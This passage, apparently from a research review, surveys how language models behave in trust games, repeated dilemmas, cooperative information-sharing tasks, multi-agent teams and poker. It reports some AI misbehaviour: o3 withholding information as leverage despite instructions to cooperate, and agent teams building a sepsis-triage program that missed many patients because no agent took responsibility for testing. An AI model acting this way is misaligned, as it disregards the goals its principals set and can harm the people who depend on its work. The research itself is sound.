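The copy trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record and about $7 to a device with the same record. A general dislike of risk can't explain this, since the displayed returns were identical. But a self-interested sender would have sent nothing to the device either, because it returned little. The model may have been generous to the other participant, who kept whatever the device didn't return, or it may have ignored the record. After the exploitative training, a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed a similar but much smaller preference, sending $3.50 to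 the device and $1.50 to the person.

Kumar and colleagues also found that models with similar expectations can send different amounts. When the receiver was an AI-assistant user with a generous record, the two Qwen copies both expected about $15 back on $10, but one sent about $8.60 and the other $3.70. Researchers therefore need to measure what a model sends as well as ask what it expects.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play a related one-round game as a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price, which the seller can accept or reject. As in the Trust Game, the first player can create value but depends on the second to share it.

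No seller adapted the product in the 864 games without effective protection. In the human experiment with the same structure, 41.5% of pairs made the investment without a contract. Every seller adapted the product in the 288 games where a binding option guaranteed a price of $15,000, which shows that the models could recognize the opportunity. Sellers were also right to expect low offers without protection, because when the researchers asked new buyers to price an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000.

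The main prompts told both models to maximise profit, which would encourage selfish play. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction in a separate experiment, sellers still never invested without protection. Each model was acting as a company's buyer or seller, so the result may not hold for a model playing on its own behalf. The result agrees with *CoopEval*, in which recent models defected in one-round dilemmas.

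### Should a model resemble people or create the most value?

A pair's total earnings depend only on the amount sent. A model that sends half of its money matches the human average but achieves only half of the possible gain, while one that sends everything achieves the full gain but behaves unlike most people. Which model ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the standard is similarity to people or total earnings.

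Resemblance to human behaviour is the right standard when the model is meant to stand in for people, as in Xie and Chen's study. A simulated population that always sent all its money would mislead an economist, however much it earned. Human behaviour is also somewhat useful as a reference point for agents that deal with people, because people will find it easier to predict a partner that acts roughly as they would.

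The human average has problems as a general standard, though. It is not especially good play, since senders lost money on average in Berg's experiment and in many later ones, as Ashraf (2006) points out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. It also hides most of the variation between people. A model that sends exactly $5 every time closely matches the average but resembles no group of people that economists have studied. Estimates of the variation also need care. Yan and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.114 for the share returned, which seems far too narrow for individuals, given that 12 of Berg's 28 receivers gave back almost nothing. That figure probably describes how the averages of different experiments vary.

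A model may also match people's choices closely because of the text it was trained on. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and human preferences. After this training, the models predicted people's choices better in one-round games, but not in games with a history. One suggested reason is that textbooks and papers cover one-round games heavily.

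Models that resemble humans more closely aren't obviously safer either. Yan and colleagues found that models whose expectations were closer to the human distribution tended to score worse on a benchmark of risky outputs. This is weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among three correlations across a small set of models, but it doesn't support treating the human average as a safety target.

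Joint gain is useful because it measures the benefit that cooperation is meant to produce. In the seller and buyer game, each failure to adapt the product wastes $4,000 that the two companies could have shared, and joint gain includes that loss even if people would have wasted the money too. But joint gain ignores who gets the money. If a sender gives $10 to a receiver who returns the human average of 37.2%, the pair gains $20, but the sender gets only $1.16 of it. If the receiver returns nothing, the pair still gains $20 but the sender loses the full $10, so a company wouldn't want that sender to handle its purchases.

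Joint gain is the better standard for an agent that will act for someone, provided the results also give each player's own payoff. Yan and colleagues make the related argument that trust in AI systems should be calibrated rather than as high as possible. In the Trust Game, a calibrated sender would send a lot to receivers with good records and little to those with bad ones. Testing this requires reference opponents that play as receivers, some that are reliable and some that cheat.

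### The limits of a single round

A one-round game has an advantage over a repeated one because any money the receiver returns is a sacrifice, with no later round in which to benefit. If the controls are in place and the model gets no instructions about goals, the result is good evidence of its default disposition under that prompt. Running the prompt a thousand times makes the average more precise but doesn't show what the model would do under a different prompt.

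The model might still behave as though the relationship could continue. Yao and colleagues checked for this by removing the sentence that described the deal as a one-off. Sellers invested in none of 640 unprotected games without the sentence and in one of 640 with it.

A single round of the Trust Game can't show how a model responds to betrayal, because the sender moves first and the game ends before it can react to the amount returned. An ultimatum game allows one reaction, since the second player can reject a low offer at its own expense. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations, so it wasn't willing to give up even $1 to punish the other player. This result doesn't show whether it would cooperate with the same player again.

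Giving the sender a record of the receiver's past behaviour brings a one-round game closer to repeated play, but the record describes how the receiver treated other people. Senders can also respond to the record erratically. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the copy of the model trained on helpful users sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges, but $4.30 after seeing ten.

Reputation is also missing, because no later partner will learn what either player did. A model that cheats in one round might cooperate if cheating had consequences, and a model that cooperates might keep doing so even with a partner who exploits it every time. In *LLMsPark*, GPT-4 rose from twelfth place to first when the Trust Game lasted several rounds instead of one.

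## How far repeated games can stand in for real cooperation

Repetition can make cooperation profitable, because a partner who has been treated well may return the favour, so even a player who cares only about its own payoff may cooperate. Repeated games are therefore a good test of whether a model can maintain a useful relationship, but a much weaker test of how it would treat a partner who could do nothing for it.

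### When cooperation pays

In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after every round the same two players play another with probability δ (delta). If δ is 0.8, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 5 rounds on average.

Suppose player B cooperates until A defects, and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3) and P the payoff for mutual defection (1). A selfish player A can compare two plans:

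- Cooperate throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Defect from now on: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma scores 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. The opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout gives the player a higher total than defecting if δ, the weight placed on each round relative to the one before, is above (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a δ of 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9, so even a selfish player should cooperate. At 0.25, defecting is worth more, at about 5.3 points compared with 4 for cooperating.

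The condition does not include the payoff of 0 for a betrayed cooperator, because the calculation assumes that B will start by cooperating. That payoff matters a lot to a player who doubts this, so a model that defects in the first round when δ is 0.6 may be cautious rather than greedy.

Future rounds stop giving selfish players a reason to cooperate if both know which round is last. In round 10 of 10, there are no later rounds to consider, so a selfish player defects. Both players can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 9 will affect round 10, and they defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from round 1 onward.

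People follow this reasoning only partly. According to Affonso, 10 to 20% typically still cooperate in the last round. Cooperation rates varied much more among the models Affonso tested, which had information that most games lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54% until round 9, then never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 100% in round 1 to 57% in round 10. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds could have taken both models for cooperative partners.

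Cooperation in the last round is useful evidence because it can't win cooperation in later rounds. Opus's 57% cooperation rate in that round may understate its willingness to cooperate with a cooperative partner, since its opponents included programs that always defect. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so much of the decline in its cooperation may have been retaliation. But Affonso points out that the model may not have reasoned backward from the last round. The frontier models also played each game only once against each opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

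Even without a known end, a repeated game can have many equilibria. If δ is high enough, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Unfair arrangements can be equilibria too. If B always cooperates while A defects every third round, A averages about 3.7 points a round and B averages 2. B may accept this because the threatened alternative, mutual defection, would give B only 1. The general result, known as a folk theorem, is that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. A low cooperation rate may therefore mean only that two models settled into a bad equilibrium, and a high rate may come from an arrangement that favors one of them.

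### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, submitted in 2023 and published in 2025) was one of the first large studies of repeated play. GPT-4, two GPT-3 models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 played 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. GPT-4 earned the most overall.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also used a simple program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every later round. Each player earned 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 and the cooperator earned 0. GPT-4 therefore finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in round 2, it would have earned 72 and the program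 82. Continuing to defect thus raised GPT-4's score by 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54.

The researchers checked whether GPT-4 kept defecting because it had failed to notice that the other player, a program, would cooperate again. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again. The added sentence changed neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds, so GPT-4's continued defection depended at least partly on how the prompt described the other player.

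GPT-4 played no differently in the last round, or when the researchers varied the probability of another round. This counts against explaining its play by the condition above, since a player calculating the value of future rounds should have responded to both. Akata and colleagues suggest that the model could not reason backwards from the end.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) gave the opposite impression. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated more than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All of these models are now very old. The two studies mainly show that neither "unforgiving" nor "nice" describes language models in general.

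### CoopEval and the loss of cooperation with new partners

*CoopEval* is the broadest recent comparison of ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Its four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a Trust Game in which the receiver decides without seeing what the sender did. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own total points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, with three runs of each combination of players, game and rules.

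The researchers compared the plain one-round games with four ways of changing them.

Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds. This is enough for selfish players to cooperate in all four games, according to the condition derived above.

| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff if all defect | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
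|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust Game (receiver) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the reputation games, players get a new random partner each round and see what that partner did recently. A second version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. This could help a player tell a partner who defected to punish a cheat from one who defected against a cooperator.

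Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, a mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player if only that player delegates. Delegating is then safe, because a player who doesn't delegate can't exploit one who does.

A contract makes payments depend on the players' moves. With the payoffs in the table, for example, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector would yield 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. This makes cooperation the best move whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

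Each score below is an average across all four games. A score of 0 means the players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common and the others died out.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
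| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition raised the score from 0.07 to 0.59, but changing partners roughly halved it. Extra information about earlier partners didn't help, although the difference between the two reputation scores is well within their margins of error.

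In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, even though a good record is supposed to earn trust. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100% of first rounds, before any player had a record to judge. A model that cooperates well with one familiar partner may therefore do much worse in a market where it keeps meeting new ones.

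The models usually gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, most often maximising their own payoff or playing an equilibrium strategy. That fits the benchmark's purpose, which was to find rules that work even for selfish agents. It also means a high score in repeated games is mostly evidence of strategic skill. With only one round, five of the six models almost always defected. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it mostly contributed nothing.

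Payoffs can also mislead, because ranking models by points can put a more generous partner below a less generous one. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which made little difference in the repeated game. All three values are above 0.5, the threshold above which a selfish player could sensibly cooperate, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. A test of whether the future matters needs at least one value below the threshold.

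### What the payoff matrix leaves out

A prompt that lists the payoffs removes much of the difficulty of cooperating in ordinary life. The model can read from the payoff matrix that another party is affected, which moves help that party, and by how much. An agent that orders supplies has to notice for itself that a late change will make the supplier work through the weekend.

The option to leave also changes the incentives. Grim trigger works because the defector must face the same partner again. If A can betray B and then find a new partner who doesn't know about the betrayal, A earns 5 in every round instead of 3, and no value of δ makes cooperation worthwhile. Leaving can also protect a victim, who no longer has to choose between being exploited and retaliating. *CoopEval* cites theoretical work on games in which players can look for a new partner, but doesn't test any of these games.

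Real partners also rarely have equal power, and a symmetric game can't show how a model behaves when it has more power than its partner. Suppose that A is a large company that could easily replace B, so A gets 2.5 points a round instead of 1 if the relationship breaks down. A's threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, while B's stays at 0.5. At a δ of 0.6, only B has reason to cooperate.

### Help that costs nothing

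In a social dilemma, a player has a selfish reason to defect. In much ordinary cooperation there is no such reason, as when someone forwards a document to a colleague. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this kind of help in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, and several models failed.

Ten agents, all copies of one model, worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and had two tasks at a time. A task needed four pieces, and other agents usually held most of them. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender still had it afterwards. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the company's total revenue.

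The best policy is simply to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks. The researchers then automated each side of the exchange in separate tests. To test cooperation, they had the system make all the requests, so the models only had to answer them and submit tasks. To test competence, they had the system answer every request, so the models only had to ask and submit. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

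| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when the system handled the replies. Its notes suggest that it did so badly otherwise because it held information back. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though no rule allowed agents to sell information. Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned neither withholding nor leverage.

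Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as failing to cooperate, but this is doubtful. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Automating the requests cut its output by two thirds, and it left many tasks unsubmitted even when it had all the pieces. The automated test was meant to separate willingness from ability, but the flood of automatic messages may have overwhelmed the model and made the job harder.

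Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, and spelling out the best policy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Like repetition, though, the bonus gives a selfish agent a reason to help, which is a drawback if the aim is to measure disposition.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it can detect failures that a dilemma can't. A selfish player gains by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it gains nothing by withholding, and the prompt asks it to share. A model that withholds has therefore either misread the situation as a contest or disregarded the goal it was given.

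### Teams that work well together and still do harm

Agents can also share information, finish their tasks and agree on a goal, yet produce a result that none of them would have produced alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics.

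Refusals accounted for some of the ethics gap. When one agent in a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But for Claude Opus 4.1, the gap shrank only from 2.9 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers removed all refusals. So the option to leave, which the repeated games omit, mattered in these teams, and it worked against the agent that objected on ethical grounds.

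*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why such gaps arise. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss to save money. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

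The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

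This explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A similar change worked best for Opus 4.1 in the consulting tasks, where most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All five models were from the Claude family, so other families may behave differently.

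These programmers had a common goal and did what the manager asked, so they would not count as defectors under any payoff matrix. But the patients needed one of them to look beyond its own assignment, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has no move that represents doing so.

### Whether play in games predicts behaviour elsewhere

Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, appear in both Affonso's games and the sepsis task, which allows a small but direct comparison. They cooperated at almost the same rate in the games, around 70%, but in the sepsis task the gap between team and single agent was 35 points for one and 1 point for the other. Both results can be right, since the games and the task measure different things, but nobody could have predicted the difference between these two teams from the models' cooperation rates.

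There is also slight evidence that repeated games can stand in for real cooperation. In Affonso's study, GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28%. In the costless-help study, with requests automated, GPT-5 Mini reached 19% of the ceiling and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%. The order is the same in both studies, but two models would fall in the same order half the time by chance.

Economists have had a similar dispute about people. Steven Levitt and John List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that people may behave more generously in a laboratory because an experimenter is watching, the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. They cited List's study of sports card dealers, who rewarded generous offers with better cards in the laboratory. At a real market the dealers did this much less, and mainly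 when they had a local reputation to protect. Their apparent gratitude was partly an investment in future business. Repeated games pose the same problem for language models.

Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* whether people's choices in several games predicted how they behaved when they had a chance to help in a natural setting, and what they reported having done in the past. The choices predicted both poorly.

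A single game and a single good deed are both noisy measurements, which may partly explain why the correlation between them is weak. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the observed correlation is only 0.18. In *Increasing the External Validity of Social Preference Games by Reducing Measurement Error*, Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts over two weeks. Single games and single acts were only weakly related, but the games predicted behaviour much better when the researchers combined results from many games and many acts.

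Noise can explain a weak link between people's play in repeated games and their real cooperation, but it explains less with language models. A researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times for little money and average away the random variation. If the link is still weak, random variation can't be the reason. Differences caused by the wording of the prompt remain, however many times the same wording is run. Levitt and List's objection applies more strongly to models, because a model may recognise a well-known game from its training text and reproduce the usual play.

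### Making repeated play better evidence

The first improvement is to replace the known last round with a random end. The prompt should give the chance of another round, and the researcher should test at least one value on each side of the threshold above which cooperation can benefit a selfish player. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 would be suitable. A selfish player who calculates correctly will defect at 0.2 and may cooperate at 0.8. If a model cooperates equally at both, and can correctly identify in a separate conversation which choice would earn it more, then concern for its future payoff can't explain its behaviour.

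Matches with a random end vary in length, which makes the scores noisy. *CoopEval* avoided this by always running 15 rounds and weighting each round by the chance that the match would have lasted that long. A separate set of matches with an announced last round is worth running, because cooperation in that round has no future reward.

Researchers can test how much a model's cooperation depends on the relationship by having it play with one partner throughout, with strangers who see its record, and with strangers who don't. In the third case, each round is in effect a one-round game, so any remaining cooperation lowers the model's own score. The partners should include other models, since a model that cooperates with copies of itself may not cooperate with anyone else.

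Researchers can test whether a model forgives by pairing it with a partner that defects once. Akata and colleagues' program defected in round 1, before the players had any relationship to repair. Defecting in round 4, after three rounds of cooperation, would be closer to a lapse by a trusted partner. The researcher can then count how many rounds pass before the model cooperates again, and repeat the match with a sentence in the prompt about possible mistakes. The model should also play a partner that keeps defecting, because a model that forgives everything is easy to exploit. Affonso reports how often each model cooperates after a defection, but that figure combines opponents that lapsed once with opponents that never cooperated. If the players can talk, the researcher can also compare what they promised with what they did.

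The most informative check is a matched task outside the game. Suppose a company wants an agent to deal with its suppliers. Alongside a repeated Trust Game, it could test the agent with two simulated inboxes. In one, a supplier asks for a delivery forecast that the agent loses nothing by sharing. In the other, the agent could profit by concealing a change of plan. The prompts should not mention games or points, and the supplier should sometimes be one that the agent won't deal with again. Automating one side of the exchange, as in the costless-help study, would help show whether the agent withheld the forecast or never found it, as long as the automation doesn't flood the agent with messages.

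Comparing a few models on the game and the task won't settle whether behavior in one predicts behavior in the other, because with eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher can learn more by changing one thing for each model, such as adding an instruction to consider the partner's interests, and measuring the effect on both the game and the task. If the instruction makes a model cooperate in the game but doesn't stop it from concealing the change of plan from the supplier, the company shouldn't rely on the game when choosing its agent.

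## Measuring play under hidden information with poker

In a repeated game, it is hard to tell whether a model cooperates by disposition or because cooperating raises its own score. Two-player poker avoids this problem because it is zero-sum, so the players have no reason to cooperate. It measures a model's skill at bluffing and at making decisions without seeing the other player's cards.

The standard version in AI research is heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a small blind from one player and a big blind, twice as large, from the other. Each player gets two private cards. The players bet after receiving these cards, then again after three shared cards appear face up, after a fourth, and after a fifth. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. Otherwise, the player can check (pass) or bet. "No-limit" means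 that a bet can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand made from a player's own cards and the shared ones wins the pot. Researchers give results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, written bb/100.

### How much bluffing is correct

A simplified game with a single bet is enough to work out how often to bluff. The pot holds *P* chips. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet *B* chips. The caller has a hand that beats only the worthless one, and must call or fold if the bettor bets.

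Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a strong hand, so calling breaks even when

*b*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *b*)*B*, which gives *b* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*)

The caller does better by always calling if the bettor bluffs more often than this, and by always folding if the bettor bluffs less often.

Now let *c* be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins *P* when the caller folds and loses *B* when the caller calls, so bluffing breaks even when

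(1 − *c*)*P* = *cB*, which gives *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*)

When both players use these shares, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets called |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and the bettor bluffs just often enough that the opponent calls half the time. A bluff is then as likely to win 100 as to lose 100, so on average it earns nothing. A strong hand wins 100 when the opponent folds and 200 when the opponent calls, for an average of 150. If the bettor never bluffed, an attentive opponent would always fold, and a strong hand would win only the 100 chips in the pot. Scoring each bluff by whether the opponent folded therefore misses most of its value, which comes from getting strong hands called.

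Since the correct share of bluffs depends only on the pot and the bet, bluffing too much and bluffing too little are both mistakes. A well-judged bluff is therefore evidence of skill rather than a willingness to deceive. A model that rarely bluffs may be reluctant to deceive, or it may just play timidly. One test could present the same payoffs as an abstract problem, with no cards and nobody to mislead. If the model then chose the equivalent of bluffing more often, that would suggest reluctance to deceive.

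### Separating skill from luck

A good player can lose at poker for thousands of hands in a row. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated a million hands between two poker programs and found that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 26 chips. The big blind was 2 chips, so this is 13 big blinds. The standard error of an average over *n* hands is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, which in bb/100 comes to

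100 × 13/√*n* = 1,300/√*n*

After 5,000 hands, the standard error is about 18 bb/100, so the 95% margin of error is about 36 bb/100. Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Reducing the margin of error to 5 bb/100 takes about 260,000 hands. Showing that one model is 5 bb/100 better than another takes twice as many hands for each model, because both scores are uncertain.

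Matches against people have run into this problem. Four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. That is consistent with the formula, which gives a standard error of 4.6 bb/100 after 80,000 hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that the match testing a later program, Libratus, lasted 20 days.

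Burch and colleagues' AIVAT method reduces the number of hands needed to measure skill by calculating how lucky each player was and subtracting that luck from their results. It starts with a rough estimate of what every situation in the game is worth, which can come from a poker program playing against itself. It then makes three adjustments.

1. **Cards.** Suppose the next card will be one of two equally likely cards, and the estimates put the player's position at +30 chips after one and −10 after the other. The average is +10. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 20 from the player's result, and if the bad card comes, it adds 20.
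2. **Moves by a player whose strategy the researcher knows.** Good players choose partly at random. If a program calls 60% of the time in some situation and happens to fold, its opponent has been lucky or unlucky, and AIVAT corrects for this in the same way.
3. **Hidden cards of that player.** The opponent couldn't see these cards and would have made the same moves whatever they were. AIVAT therefore replaces the actual result with an average over all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold each of them and play as it did.

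These adjustments don't favour either player, even when the estimates are poor. In the example, the corrections of −20 and +20 cancel out on average even if the two positions weren't worth +30 and −10. A player therefore cannot improve its expected score by adapting its play to the method. Poor estimates only mean that AIVAT removes less of the luck.

In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to 8. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this reduction to about a third means about a tenth as many hands. With AIVAT, reaching a margin of error of 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 25,000 hands.

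The full method requires the exact strategy of at least one player. A poker program can supply its probabilities for every hand it might hold, but a language model usually can't. When two language models play each other, only the adjustment for cards can be used. An older method that makes only this adjustment lowered the standard deviation by 18% in the same tests, which means about a third fewer hands are needed for the same precision.

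### Language models against a near-perfect opponent

Provost and colleagues tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium, which poker players call "game-theory optimal" (GTO) play. In 2022, the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt gave the cards and the betting so far, with an instruction to maximise expected value. The models had no calculators or other tools.

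The table gives selected results in bb/100. Its standard errors come from the detailed results because the margins in the main results are sometimes one standard error and sometimes two.

| Player | Result after removing luck | Standard error | Chips actually won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
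| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Program that never folds or raises | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips against a superhuman poker program, but they were losing players who got lucky, so their chip totals alone overstate their skill. The first three models are too close to rank because the gaps between them are smaller than their standard errors.

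Always folding is a useful baseline because it takes no skill. A player who always folds loses half a big blind per hand in one seat and at most one big blind in the other, which averages to at most 75 bb/100. Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did not clearly do better than this baseline, and GPT-4 lost more than twice as much. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 took less than three years.

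AIVAT saves money by reducing the number of hands needed. In the test, GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands at the highest reasoning setting cost $1,915. At that price, the 260,000 hands needed without AIVAT would cost about $100,000 for one model, while the 25,000 needed with it would cost under $10,000.

The models lost some of their chips mainly because they misread the cards. GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, which makes a flush seem more likely than it is. Older models made stranger mistakes. GPT-4 once said that the shared cards included five fives, although a deck has only four. Provost and colleagues think that misreadings explain some of the gap to GTO Wizard AI but not all of it. A researcher could check this by describing the hand in words in the prompt, such as "a king and a nine of different suits", and measuring how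 much the score improves.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same program in April and May 2026. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). GPT-5.5's score is the best of any model with a plain prompt, but its lead over GPT-5.3 is within the margin of error.

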